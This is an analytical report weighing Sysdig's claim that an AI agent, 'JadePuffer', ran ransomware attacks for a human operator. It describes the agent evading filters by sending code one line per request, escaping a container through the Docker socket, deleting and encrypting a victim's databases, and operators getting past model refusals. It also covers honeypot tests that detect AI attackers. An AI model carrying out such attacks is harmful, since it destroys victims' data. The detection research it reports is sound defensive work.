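Nacos stores each password as a hash, a scrambled form that it can compare with a password but can't turn back into one. The agent had to compute a hash before adding the account. Its first payload started a second copy of Python to compute the hash with a library called bcrypt. Clark says the second copy may not have had access to the library. It would then have returned nothing, and the agent would have stored a blank hash that no password could match. The corrected payload loaded the library directly, printed its version number to confirm that it was there, and replaced the account.

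Clark told CyberScoop that the agent "read the error" and changed its approach. But according to his report, the failed login returned no token, which wouldn't show why it failed. The published code also collects any error message from the second copy of Python without displaying it. The agent more likely got its clue at 19:34:48, when it computed a hash the same way again. Clark doesn't publish that payload or its output, but if the payload printed the result, the agent would have seen a blank.

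The corrected payload changed both the password and the way of computing the hash, and there may have been a third difference. With the Python library that the agent used for its encryption code, changes to a database are normally lost unless the code "commits" them, or makes them permanent. The corrected payload commits its changes, but the published part of the first one doesn't. If Clark's extract is complete there, the first account was never saved, and the repair worked for a reason he doesn't mention. The agent reacted quickly and sensibly, but this doesn't prove that it understood what had gone wrong.

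A fixed script could contain all these steps as fallbacks, but it would normally move from one to the next in a fraction of a second. The gaps of 11 to 19 seconds better fit a model that has to read a result and write more code.

They are also too short for someone typing from scratch. The published part of the corrected payload is about 500 characters long, which would take about a minute to type at 100 words a minute. Morin's claim on the podcast that a person couldn't even work out the problem in 31 seconds is too strong. An experienced administrator might guess the cause at once and edit the earlier payload, though doing so in 19 seconds would be difficult.

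A person with a coding assistant is harder to exclude. Someone quick could, at least once, paste a result into a chat window and run the returned code, all in under half a minute. Some assistants can also run code themselves once the user approves it. A user could easily press a key to approve each step within 11 seconds, and from the first server this would look the same as an agent that needed no approval.

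### A deletion that MySQL refused

The other repair that Clark emphasises came after MySQL blocked a deletion. The agent switched off the foreign key check and tried again, which Clark argues required understanding why the deletion had failed.

It required at least reading the reply. A script that deletes databases can switch the check off from the start, and MySQL's own backup tool writes files that switch it off before replacing tables. Here the code switched it off only after a failure, which a fixed script would do only if its author had planned for that failure.

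But the repair took little insight, because the foreign key normally appears in MySQL's error message and switching off the check is a common remedy. Clark writes that the deletion failed "silently", but if there was no message, it is unclear how the agent knew what to fix. The published remedy was also misapplied, since it affects only later connections. Either a model or a person in a hurry could make that mistake.

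Clark's report shows a single corrected payload straight after the failure, but on the podcast in August he described the agent trying different things to get around the problem. Both accounts can be true if the report shows only the last attempt. Several wrong attempts would be weaker evidence of accurate diagnosis but better evidence that something was reacting live. Clark gives no times for this episode, the MinIO listing, or the moment when the agent gave up on forging a Nacos token, so speed can't rule out a person in any of the three.

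### Six hundred payloads

Clark reported more than 600 payloads, and in August he put the number at 600 to 800. He says they arrived in a "compressed window" but doesn't say how long it was. Morin gave a duration only for the extortion stage, about 30 minutes.

The steps in the login episode came 13.5 seconds apart on average, which gives a rough idea of the pace. At that rate, sending 600 payloads one at a time would take two and a quarter hours. A person probably couldn't copy results and code between two windows that quickly for so long, but could easily have approved steps with a keypress or glanced at the screen now and then.

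The number of payloads alone does little to rule out a fixed script, since a program can send thousands of requests in a minute. Clark's description of the payloads as distinct and purposeful is better evidence. He doesn't explain how he counted them, for example whether payloads that differ only in the address they test count as distinct.

He also said on the podcast that language models are "noisy" attackers that go down wrong paths and produce strange errors. Such mistakes are also modest evidence against a script, because an author who had tested a script would have removed many of them.

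### Text that only a reader could use

The best evidence against a fixed script is the agent's response to text that Sysdig planted, which Clark's July report describes in two sentences. The agent read ordinary prose on the target and then acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the prose. This happened again in sessions weeks apart.

In August, Clark explained how the test works. His team hides the location of a resource in a paragraph without writing it out. They encode the paragraph and sometimes write it in a rare language. To find the resource, a reader has to decode the text, understand it and piece together the address or file path. Sysdig then watches for a request to that location.

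Attack scripts usually find such locations by searching for text formatted like a web address or a file path, and Clark's paragraphs contain no such text. A script could pass the test by sending the paragraphs to a language model and acting on the answer, but then a model would be choosing the next step, which is what the test is meant to detect.

A person could pass too, as Clark acknowledged. Someone could paste the paragraph into an AI assistant, get the location and go there. It would help to know how quickly the request followed the reading, but Clark doesn't say. He also hasn't published the text, or said how often JadePuffer ignored it. Keeping the text secret is understandable, since attackers could teach their agents to avoid it, but it means outsiders can't check the most convincing part of Sysdig's case.

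Sysdig had used a simpler version of this technique on another attacker in late May. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder on a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python. The server returned an error message with a planted reference to an address, and the intruder requested that address. If the address was written out in full, a script that collects addresses could have done the same. Describing the location only in sentences rules out such a script.

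### How reliable are tests for AI attackers?

Clark said Sysdig hadn't invented the planted-text test. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early version built at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. The researchers put decoy servers on ten internet addresses and let attackers log in and type commands. They hid text in the login greeting, files and the output of common commands. One planted message mentioned a secret command that worked only with the name of the first US president, which a language model could supply but a script couldn't.

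A person would too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds. A person needs several seconds to read the text and type a reply.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible agents. Dropzone AI, a security vendor, gives a later total of more than 12.4 million attempts, with nine responses to the planted text and three confirmed agents. Reworr and Volkov describe one attacker that followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so they thought it was probably a person.

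JadePuffer's gaps of 11 to 19 seconds would look human by that standard, but this isn't a fair comparison because Palisade's decoy required one short command, while JadePuffer's agent was writing whole programs. Speed also doesn't separate agents from scripts, since most of the ordinary bots that attacked Palisade's decoys also answered within 1.7 seconds. A time limit is useful only if it suits the task and is combined with evidence of something a script can't do.

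Reworr and Volkov could not find out who was behind the eight sessions, so they couldn't calculate an error rate. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) does report error rates, but for identifying which model is attacking. Its decoy services withhold something the agent is trying to get, such as a set of keys, until the agent names its model and writes a few short work notes. If the agent gives no usable name, a program compares the style of its notes with samples from known models.

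This method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoy services. A separate decoy identified the software around the model in 92% of runs, partly by measuring how long that software waits for a slow reply. In another test, when the researchers told agents to give a false name, the name they gave was right only 8% of the time, but writing style alone still identified the model in 77% of runs.

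Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how often such a test would mistake a person or a script for an agent. That error rate matters most for JadePuffer, and Sysdig hasn't published it for its own test.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried a cruder kind of planted text, which told the agent to report its model's name to a certain address. In 30 runs with five models, the agents sent something to that address 27 times, but never their own name. Every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of the 21 runs examined for this, the agent also called the machine a trap, but the agents kept attacking.

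That is encouraging for Sysdig's test, which requires only a visit to the hidden location. But an agent that notices the text may warn its operator.

Seeing the program contact a language model would be more direct evidence of an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run on company computers without permission, compares an agent with a script that performs the same actions and makes the same pattern of connections. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both or miss both. The study's detector tells them apart by checking whether the program connects to a known language model service.

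Sysdig observed the attack only from the target's end. The published payloads contain no calls to a language model, so the model's traffic probably passed between the operator's own machines and a model provider, where Sysdig could not see it. Pasquini and colleagues describe another case, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found session logs and settings files that an attacker had accidentally exposed. These files identified both the model and the agent software. Nobody has published similar evidence for JadePuffer.

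### Did anyone step in?

Sysdig uses the attack's timeline and scripts to tell an agent from a person who prompts a model during the attack. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Morin (2026) writes that a person leaves gaps in the timeline while thinking, and that changes in their prompts show up as changes in the scripts, whereas an agent "doesn't pause".

The rule is reasonable but can fail in both directions. An agent may pause because a scan is slow or because its model provider limits how often it can send requests. A person who only approves each step may leave no noticeable break.

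Outsiders can't apply the rule to JadePuffer, because the login episode is the only part of the first attack with a step-by-step timeline. Clark gives only durations for other parts, such as the eight minutes the agent spent looking for a way out of the container and the two minutes between the two versions of the ransom note. Nothing published shows whether there were long gaps between those parts.

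JadePuffer also worked in sessions weeks apart. Someone presumably started each session and could have changed the instructions in between, so the agent worked on its own for at most one session at a time.

Clark writes that the origin of the root password is unknown. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, but nobody has said when the agent received it. The agent could have gone from break-in to ransom note alone if the password was in its original instructions, but if the operator supplied it later, a person stepped in just before the most damaging part of the attack. Clark also writes that the agent repaired the Nacos login without human intervention. He is probably right about those 31 seconds, but he has much less evidence that nobody intervened during the attack as a whole.

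### Was the first server a decoy?

The server was probably a honeypot, a decoy set up to be attacked, though Sysdig hasn't said so. Clark's first report mentions that the agent saved a stolen credentials file "inside the jail", and that Sysdig logged the file as a captured artifact. A jail is a sealed area where a program can reach only what the jail's owner has put there. Sysdig also had enough access to the server to plant text on it.

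The second attack also suggests that the Langflow server did not belong to a Sysdig customer. JadePuffer returned to it after Sysdig had published its first report, and the flaw was still open. Sysdig would have had good reason to get the flaw fixed on a customer's server.

Sysdig has confirmed that it planted text, captured what the attacker did and saw an attack on a third party's database. It hasn't said who owned the Langflow server or whether the server had any ordinary use. The server may have been a decoy, or honeypot, which is how security researchers often learn about new attacks. The Hacker News (2026) mentions that attackers had used the marimo flaw against honeypots before the intrusion that Clark reported in May. Sysdig may instead have been monitoring a customer's real server and planted the text with the owner's permission.

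A decoy would make the planted-text test more reliable, because its owner knows what text is on it and there are no ordinary users whose activity could confuse the record. The captured code and its timing would be just as real as on any other server.

The default MinIO password and the files with tempting names on the first server may have been bait. If so, the agent's success there is weak evidence of how it would cope with a real company's defences. Some of the 600-odd payloads may also have been responses to text that Sysdig planted, in which case the agent would probably have produced fewer elsewhere.

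The step from the Langflow server to the MySQL database would also look less impressive. Nothing published shows that anything the agent stole from the server helped it get into the database. The agent may have used the server mainly to launch the attack.

The damage to the database doesn't depend on any of this, because that server, by Clark's account, belonged to another organisation.

But if Sysdig owned the first server, the attack on that organisation came from a machine under Sysdig's control. People who run decoys usually restrict outgoing connections to prevent this. Sysdig hasn't said whether it did so, whether anyone was watching at the time or when it told the database's owner. Clark writes that captured payloads "show" the agent connecting to the database, so his team may have reconstructed this part of the attack afterwards.

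## What did the human behind the attack do?

As far as outsiders can tell, a person told the agent what to do. Clark told CyberScoop that a human "set up and pointed the operation", supplied its servers and chose a victim. According to ITPro, he also said that this person found the credentials for the break-in.

Clark must have inferred most of this, because Sysdig saw the attack only from the target's end. Neither article gives his evidence. He may have reasoned from the fact that the agent already had the database server's address and a working password when it connected. His reports don't show the agent finding that server on its own.

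| Decision | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of victim | A person | Clark's statements to CyberScoop and ITPro |
| Servers behind the attack | A person | The same statements. The agent's code contacted the command-and-control server, but the staging server appears only in a code comment |
| Database password | Probably supplied by a person | The agent had it without any recorded theft |
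| Instructions to the agent | Presumably a person | None published |
| Individual steps | The agent | The code, its pace and the response to planted text |
| Repairs | The agent | The Nacos login, repaired 31 seconds after it failed |
| Ransom note | Probably the agent | The agent's code created the note and later added the exact number of settings, but the operator may have supplied some of the text |
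| Payment address | Unknown | It is both a documentation example and a live wallet |

Choosing the victim may have taken little effort. An operator with passwords for many exposed databases could have picked one from a list, or given the agent the whole list. In the July attack, the ransomware ran with a label that Clark thinks the operator used to keep track of several targets, but the agent could have made up the label.

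Inside the database server, the agent itself ranked databases for deletion. Clark wrote in his first report that it "reasoned about its targets", which is fair if the targets are those databases. The remark doesn't mean that the agent picked the organisation.

### Where did the database password come from?

Clark writes that the origin of the root password is unknown and that his team did not see the agent take it from the victim's systems. Sysdig still had that wording on its website after his interviews. CyberScoop concluded that a person had obtained the password in an earlier compromise, but this is the reporter's sentence, not a quotation from Clark. ITPro's "initial credentials" are presumably the same password, since the agent needed no credentials to get into Langflow.

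The password almost certainly came from outside the attack that Sysdig recorded. Clark's team captured the agent's searches for credentials on the first server, and Clark would have had strong reason to report it if one of them had found the password to the victim's database.

A person probably also passed the password on, because someone had to put it in the agent's instructions or somewhere the agent could read it. But that person didn't necessarily steal it, because JadePuffer worked in sessions weeks apart, and an agent could have found the password in a session that Sysdig never saw.

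The evidence for an earlier break-in is weaker. MySQL on this server accepted connections from the open internet, so anyone could have tried common passwords until one worked. The operator could also have bought the password from another criminal or found it in code published by mistake. Clark removed the password from his extracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it was easy to guess, but Sysdig could disclose that without publishing the password.

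If a person did supply the password, the agent never had to work out how to get into the database. The victim also has a practical reason to want to know how the password was obtained. If it was stolen in an earlier break-in rather than guessed, another of the victim's machines might still be compromised.

### A payment address from the documentation

According to Clark, the Bitcoin address in the first ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation and in the repository of its main software. Language models train on a lot of such text. The address is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins and has 737 confirmed transactions. Its balance is zero because someone has moved every deposit out immediately.

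One of Clark's two explanations is that the model hallucinated the address by repeating an example from its training data. The wallet would then belong to an unconnected person who collects whatever strangers send, including any ransom. On this account, the operator either gave the agent no address or failed to make it use the right one, and didn't correct the note.

His other explanation is that the operator controls the wallet and gave the agent its address. In that case, the operator could collect the money and may have been receiving payments for a long time.

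In this second case, Clark says the address "happens to coincide" with the one in the documentation, and ITPro also reports coincidence as one of his explanations. But two people can't realistically end up with the same address by chance, because an address of this type contains a 160-bit number, calculated from the conditions for spending the money, that has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values. If the operator controls the wallet, either the documentation's example was the operator's own address from the start or the operator gained control of it later. Both are possible, but they require more explanation than a model repeating a familiar string.

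The wallet's history doesn't rule out an unconnected owner. Bitcoin developers have argued for years about whether example addresses should be able to receive payments. In *BIP321*, a discussion about one of Bitcoin's technical documents, one objection to valid example addresses is that a warning doesn't protect people who copy the address out of a block of code without reading the warning. A language model could similarly repeat an address without its warning.

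If each deposit led to one transfer out, there were about 370 deposits, averaging an eighth of a bitcoin. That would be large for an accidental payment at recent prices, but it was worth less than a dollar in April 2012, when, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Pay to script hash*, Bitcoin introduced this type of address. Clark doesn't say when the deposits arrived.

The immediate transfers suggest that a program monitors the wallet. Either an extortionist or someone who collects stray payments might run one. The address doesn't reveal who can spend the money or how many people have to approve it. According to Bitcoin Wiki, the owner can require several signatures, a password or some other condition, and the sender doesn't need to know which.

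Clark doesn't mention the other possibility that a person copied the example address into the agent's instructions as a placeholder and forgot to replace it. The captured code would look the same as if the model had supplied the address from memory. In either case, the note would have directed payments to a wallet the operator didn't control.

The victim could still have paid by emailing the address in the note to ask where to send the money. The published note from the July attack gives the same email address for getting payment instructions and contains no Bitcoin address. On the podcast where Clark also appeared, Morin said that both notes contained the same wallet address, but the text of the second note doesn't support this. The operator may have dropped the Bitcoin address after noticing a mistake, or may have preferred to give each victim a different one.

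Clark writes that his team can't tell which of his explanations is right because it never saw the agent's instructions. The public record of Bitcoin payments doesn't resolve this either, because it lists transfers but not the owners' names. The published note doesn't state a ransom amount, so nobody can search for a payment of the right size. A log of the agent's session would show where the address came from. Investigators might also identify the wallet's owner by tracing the money to an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

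### The model and its instructions

An agent usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it begins work. JadePuffer's could have been one sentence naming a server and asking for money, or a long plan covering every stage of the attack. Clark concludes that an operator no longer needs deep expertise in any single step. That is much easier to believe if the instructions were short, because a detailed plan could have contained the expertise that the agent appeared to supply.

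The email address in the ransom note is the best available clue to what the operator asked for. A ransom note needs a mailbox that someone can open, and the same address appeared weeks later inside a compiled ransomware program. The operator probably supplied it in June and expected the agent to extort someone, but may not have asked it to delete whole databases, or even chosen encryption as the method.

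In his first report, written before the email address reappeared, Clark wondered whether the model had invented it too. The address consists of a letter and eight digits, whereas known extortionists who attack MySQL at scale tend to use descriptive names. The name of the table that held the ransom note also didn't match any earlier MySQL campaign he knew of. One would expect an unfamiliar name from a model writing its own note, but a new criminal could just as easily have chosen it.

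Nobody has published the name of the model. CyberScoop reported that there were several, but Clark's first report doesn't support this. The only AI services it lists are those whose keys the agent was trying to steal. Sysdig may have told CyberScoop about other evidence. An operator could well use one model to plan and a cheaper one to write code, for instance, but nothing published shows that this operator did.

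It is also unclear whether the operator had to get around a model's safeguards. Companies that sell access to language models generally train them to refuse to help with crimes. An operator can try to avoid a refusal by describing the attack as an authorised security test, or by splitting it into requests that look harmless on their own. Or they can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain to refuse less.

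Clark said on the podcast that models are more likely to refuse when someone asks them to be stealthy, so operators have to be careful how they use them. This might help explain why the agents he tracks are so noisy. He was speaking about models in general, though, and didn't report that JadePuffer's model had refused anything or that anyone had tricked it.

In the first half of 2026, the threat intelligence company ZeroFox saw a growing criminal trade in stolen AI credentials and in chatbots adapted for attacks, but no ready-made kits for agent-run attacks. If ZeroFox's view of the market was reasonably complete, the operator probably didn't buy JadePuffer as a finished product. The operator could have built a custom system, given an ordinary coding agent a criminal task, or done something in between.

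### Who is the operator?

Sysdig doesn't know who was behind the attack. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig's researchers found no overlap between JadePuffer and any established ransomware group or state. Morin said the attacker could be a group or one person.

Agents make such identifications harder. Investigators often recognise attackers by their habits and tools, but a model may write similar code for many customers. Clark said on the podcast that this "messes up attribution" because everyone has access to the same models. Morin pointed out that investigators could still identify a group that gave its agent a distinctive program of its own. For the June attack, Clark described only scripts that the agent seems to have written as it went along.

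Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel whom Scholes quotes, thought the operator looked like an amateur because they had let the agent encrypt data without keeping the key and had not provided their own Bitcoin address. The lost key is good evidence of carelessness, at least if the operator wanted to be paid. The point about the address assumes that the wallet belonged to someone else, which is likely but unproven.

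Walton made these comments on 6 July, before Sysdig reported the second attack, in which the operator's new program had a proper way to preserve the key. The June operator may have been a beginner who improved quickly, possibly with an AI system's help, or a capable attacker who was trying out an agent and didn't much care about the result.

The operator's motive is not certain. CyberScoop calls JadePuffer financially motivated, while ZeroFox says only that this is "likely". The ransom note and the agent's comments about return on investment suggest that the operator wanted money, but the agent destroyed data that it could have held for ransom. An operator who mainly wanted to do damage could have left the same note as a disguise. A badly supervised attempt to make money seems more likely, since the operator came back with a program that could restore what it encrypted.

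### In what sense was the attack autonomous?

The agent probably carried out the technical work of the attack autonomously. It chose each next step, wrote code for it and changed its approach when something failed.

A stricter meaning is that the agent worked unattended from the break-in to the ransom note. This is plausible, but the published extracts contain too little detail to rule out that a person approved some steps or supplied the root password partway through.

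Some later cases are easier to classify. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware operation that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. Some parts of the operation showed signs of a human at the keyboard, and others showed signs of an AI agent running in a loop. Sysdig reported no stretch of human typing in the JadePuffer attack.

If Clark's account is right, the agent did not find its own victim or obtain its own servers. Constantin's headline, in which the agent runs the attack "solo", leaves out the human's preparation. There is also no evidence that the agent could have completed the extortion by answering the victim's emails, collecting the money and returning the data.

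Nothing suggests that the agent attacked anyone on its own initiative. When Microsoft's podcast host asked whether Sysdig was tracking people who direct agents or something more independent, Clark replied, "I think there's always a human behind it." This was his general view of the agentic attackers he follows, not new evidence about JadePuffer's operator.

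## What changed when JadePuffer came back with ENCFORGE?

In July JadePuffer entered the same server through the same Langflow flaw, but this time it attacked that server instead of moving on to someone else's database. It also brought a finished ransomware program, ENCFORGE, whereas in June the agent had written its own encryption code.

Clark doesn't date the second attack. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports a statement by the security company NCC Group that the agent returned "17 days later". The 17 days can't run from Sysdig's first report on 1 July, because that would put the return on 18 July, and Sysdig's detection rule for ENCFORGE, dated 15 July, already includes the program's fingerprint. Counting from the late June attack is consistent with the rule's date.

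When JadePuffer returned in July, it used the same contact address and attacked from the same internet address, although Sysdig had already published both. The operator either hadn't seen Sysdig's report or didn't mind being recognised.

The known victim in June was the owner of the database server, and nothing published shows JadePuffer going back there. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* nonetheless treats the return as renewed access to the original victim's systems.

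### From the container to the host

The agent began much as it had in June, by checking what machine it was on, collecting credentials and trying them on internal services. It then found the Docker socket, Docker's control channel, inside the container running Langflow. Any program that can write to the socket can tell Docker to start another container with the host's whole disk attached, so Clark treats access to the socket as equivalent to administrator access to the host.

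The agent tried to download ENCFORGE from the command-and-control server, but found no file when it checked. Clark doesn't explain why. The agent requested the program by its plain name, but the server stored it under a name beginning with a dot, which hides a file from ordinary listings. Requests for the plain name got a "not found" reply, so the agent may have asked for the wrong file. However, its download tool normally saves the error page, and the agent found nothing at all. A blocked connection or a missing folder could also explain the missing file.

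It then sent a series of Python scripts through Langflow. It built the first script by sending one line per request, so that no single request would look dangerous to a filter, and sent the later ones whole and encoded. The early versions only passed commands to Docker. Later ones started a throwaway container for each command and looked up details of the running system that an earlier version had hard-coded. The last version was meant to copy ENCFORGE from Langflow's container to the host, run a trial scan, start the encryption and count the files whose names now ended in ".locked".

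Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, but his table lists seven versions of five scripts over five minutes and 27 seconds, with gaps ranging from 22 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes. The last script has more than 2,500 characters. Someone typing 100 words a minute would need about five minutes to type it, so a person almost certainly didn't type the whole series from scratch. The possibility that a person approved an assistant's suggestions is as hard to rule out here as it was in June.

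Clark also writes that each version corrected a specific failure in the one before, but he publishes the changes without the errors. Some of the changes look like repairs. The last one, which added the real encryption run after a version that only scanned, looks more like the next step in a plan. He also reports no reaction to planted text in this session. In June, such a reaction was the best evidence against a fixed script.

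### Did ENCFORGE encrypt anything?

The published script is puzzling because it copies ENCFORGE from the same place in Langflow's container where the agent had just found the program missing. Clark presents the new route out of the container as the answer to the failed download, but that route would not help if the program never reached the container.

Perhaps a second download succeeded and Clark didn't mention it. The order of the versions supports this, because the previous one had already tried the copy and the trial scan, and it would have been odd for the agent to add the real run if both had failed. But the final script continues even if the copy fails, so sending it doesn't prove that ENCFORGE ran.

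The Hacker News concluded that the evidence establishes a live attempt at encryption but not the number of files affected. The count at the end of the script might have shown that number, but Sysdig didn't publish it. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large the campaign was and how sure the company was of the attribution, but had no answer when it published.

On the August podcast, Clark said the agent had "tried to run ransomware on the host". He said the attackers had presumably hoped to find AI models there, but there were none. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* nevertheless reports that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". Clark's July report had said only that one run would do this at a company that kept several models on shared storage.

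No published evidence shows that the second attack destroyed anything of value. If the server was a decoy, it may have held nothing of value. As far as anyone outside Sysdig can tell, the cruder attack in June did more harm.

### A key the operator could recover

ENCFORGE is designed with possible problems in mind. It only scans unless the operator explicitly tells it to encrypt. It closes programs that are holding files open, and it can resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice. It deletes itself when it finishes. The threat intelligence tools that Sysdig consulted didn't recognise it.

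ENCFORGE encrypts files with AES, using a fresh 256-bit key. The most important change is that it then encrypts that key with RSA, using a public key built into the program. The agent's June code lacked this usual step. ENCFORGE has no networking code, so for the scheme to work, the encrypted AES key has to stay on the victim's machine. A victim who paid could send it to the operator, who would decrypt it with the private key and return the decrypted key.

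ZeroFox writes that ENCFORGE corrected the June mistake. The design does correct it, but nobody has published a successful decryption. The Nitrogen group's program also looked sound, but it failed when victims needed to decrypt their files.

Clark is inconsistent about whether ENCFORGE makes one AES key per run or one per file. The operator could restore the data either way, but the difference could matter to a victim who doesn't pay. ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, which encrypts a sequence of numbers to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then combines it with the file. If two files share both a key and a starting number, they get the same stream, and a victim with a clean copy of one could use it to recover the corresponding parts of the other. A competent program avoids this by changing the starting number for each file, but Clark doesn't say whether ENCFORGE does.

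The program encrypts only selected regions of each file to save time. Some rows in a large dataset might therefore survive, but a partly encrypted model would probably be useless until someone restored the missing parts.

In the ransom note, the operator tells victims to email a "unique ID" and promises payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. The operator threatens to delete the key after seven days without contact. The published text of the note has no price or ID, though the program may add an ID when it writes the note.

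NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026) suggests that attacks by AI agents have so far served more to demonstrate the technology than to make money. That was a reasonable explanation for the June attack, in which the agent had no dependable way to return the data. It fits ENCFORGE less well, because an operator who only wanted to show off an agent would hardly need a working way to sell files back to their owner.

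ENCFORGE can't send data out, and Clark saw no sign that the agent had copied any by other means. So the operator couldn't threaten to publish anything, and a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay. Clark calls this a "destruction-first playbook", but the phrase fits the June attack better than it fits ENCFORGE, which preserves the key.

### How much of ENCFORGE is about AI?

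ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training datasets, and vector indexes, which let a program find passages close in meaning to a question. Clark concludes that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems rather than adapted from a "general-purpose file encryptor."

He lists 22 AI-related file types, about one in eight of the total, and some of those, such as Parquet tables, are common in ordinary data work. Several of the program's other features would suit an attack on any office. Its other target files include Apple office documents and the files in which Macs store passwords. The captured program was built for Linux, but it also contains code to close Outlook, Word and Microsoft's database server on Windows, and to delete the copies that Windows keeps for recovery.

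The program's help text is better evidence for Clark's view. Its two examples of file types an operator might want to add are used for small add-ons to fine-tuned models and for older model weights. Whoever wrote that was clearly thinking about AI companies. The program is most likely a general encryptor whose author added AI file types on purpose and expected to find some valuable files.

### What would it cost to lose a model?

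Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned production model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in cloud processor rental and engineers' pay. A fine-tuned model is an existing model that a company has trained further on its own data. Clark doesn't publish the calculation, the size of the model or the number of training runs. On the podcast he called $500,000 "a very safe estimate" for a medium-sized model and said a bigger company could lose much more.

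Sysdig's range is plausible for some companies, but it seems to mix the cost of developing a model with the cost of retraining it. Clark writes that a single training run is relatively cheap, and that the money goes on repeated experiments and the labour of managing them. A company that has lost a model may not have to repeat the failed experiments. If its training data and its records of what worked have survived, it might need only the last run and some testing. The cost could easily exceed Sysdig's range if the data is also lost, because the company would have to collect and check it again before training.

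Clark's claim about backups is weaker. He writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored", but then discusses restoring them from a backup and recommends keeping offline copies. A model is stored in ordinary files, and an exact copy works as well as the original. In one respect, a finished model is easier to back up than a customer database, because it stays the same until someone retrains it, while the database may change every minute.

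His more careful argument is that an old backup may lack weeks or months of further training. That is a real danger for a model still in development, or for a company that has never backed up its models because the files are so large. But the danger comes from inadequate backups rather than from anything particular to models. A vector index is even easier to recover, because the company can recompute it if the source documents survive.

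### The link between the two attacks

Clark considers the contact address the strongest link between the attacks. The June ransom note and ENCFORGE's note give the same Proton Mail address.

This link is inconclusive on its own, because Sysdig had published the address before the second attack and anyone could have copied it. A copycat would have gained little, since victims would have written to someone else's mailbox, but a person who wanted to mislead investigators might not have minded.

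The internet address is harder to imitate. Both of Clark's reports list the same one as the source of the attack, and he said on the podcast that this made the connection easy. To attack from that address and read the replies, a copycat would have had to control the same machine or have access to a service that passes on traffic for several customers. It is probably uncommon for an address to change hands and for its new user to also use the same mailbox within about three weeks.

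The shared mailbox and internet address make it very likely that one operator, or one group, was behind both attacks, even without the wallet address that Morin believed both notes shared. This evidence doesn't show that the operator used the same language model or agent software both times.

### Who wrote ENCFORGE?

Nobody has shown that AI wrote ENCFORGE. On the podcast, Clark said this is very hard to tell from a compiled program written in the Go programming language, though he thought the attackers "probably used AI to build it" because most people now would. Compiling normally removes the comments from code, and in June the comments had been among the clearest signs that a model was involved.

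In his July report, Clark compares ENCFORGE's built-in description of itself to the way AI agents annotate their scripts. But most command-line programs include help text, whether a person or an AI wrote them, so this is weak evidence that an AI wrote ENCFORGE.

It's also unclear whether the operator built ENCFORGE between the attacks. Clark writes that JadePuffer matured "in only a matter of days". ZeroFox allows for two explanations, that the operator already had ENCFORGE before the first attack or that they developed it quickly with the help of the same AI tools. The June attack is consistent with both. The agent could log in to MySQL on the database server but found no way to reach the host, so it couldn't have run a file-encrypting program there even if it had one. MySQL's own encryption function was the obvious substitute. The operator may also have got ENCFORGE from another criminal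 and added their own contact address.

The agent had less to do in July because ENCFORGE was ready-made. In June it had chosen the encryption method, written the code and probably composed at least part of the ransom note. Whoever built ENCFORGE had already settled the cipher, the default list of files and the wording of the note, so the agent's task was to get the program onto the host and start it. Many human criminals who rent ransomware from its developers work the same way.

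The work left to the agent was harder than most of what it had done in June, because it had to escape from a container, which it had failed to do on the database server. The second attack therefore shows a more capable intruder but is a weaker example of an AI agent running a ransomware attack by itself. This division of work probably suits an operator who wants to be paid. The agent can improvise where a mistake wastes a few seconds, while the encryption, where one mistake can make the data worthless to both sides, no longer depends on code the agent writes during the attack.

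### Sightings after July

ZeroFox, whose assessment uses sources up to 7 August, knew of no other attacker who had copied JadePuffer, and described the July attack as the same operator escalating its campaign. Clark and Morin mentioned no third attack in the interview published on 26 August. Microsoft also attributes an intrusion into Azure accounts to JadePuffer, but that took place in early June, before the other two attacks.

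Clark suspected a wider campaign because of the label on the ENCFORGE run, but The Hacker News found no other victims or uses of the program in his report.

The lack of reports through late August is weak evidence that JadePuffer stopped. ENCFORGE deletes itself, so a victim might have no copy to compare with Sysdig's fingerprints, and many programs could add ".locked" to the names of encrypted files. The contact address in the note would be the easiest clue to recognise, but only if the operator kept using it and the victim published the note.

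## How did the press and the security industry judge the report?

Most journalists credited the story to Sysdig and repeated it without much doubt. Few mentioned the person who had organised the attack. Security experts mostly accepted that an AI agent had been involved but disagreed about how much that mattered.

### The headlines

Muncaster's (2026) headline, *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, used the most cautious verb, "claim". It appeared in Infosecurity Magazine on the morning of 6 July. Alger's (2026) headline from the same day, *Researchers Discover First Documented Case of Agentic Ransomware*, presented the claim as true, although her first sentence says only that the researchers "believe" it.

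The Next Web covered the case twice. The headline of its 3 July article, *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), attributes the claim to researchers. Three days later, the headline of Constantin's article stated the claim as fact, though the version written for search engines added "Sysdig says".

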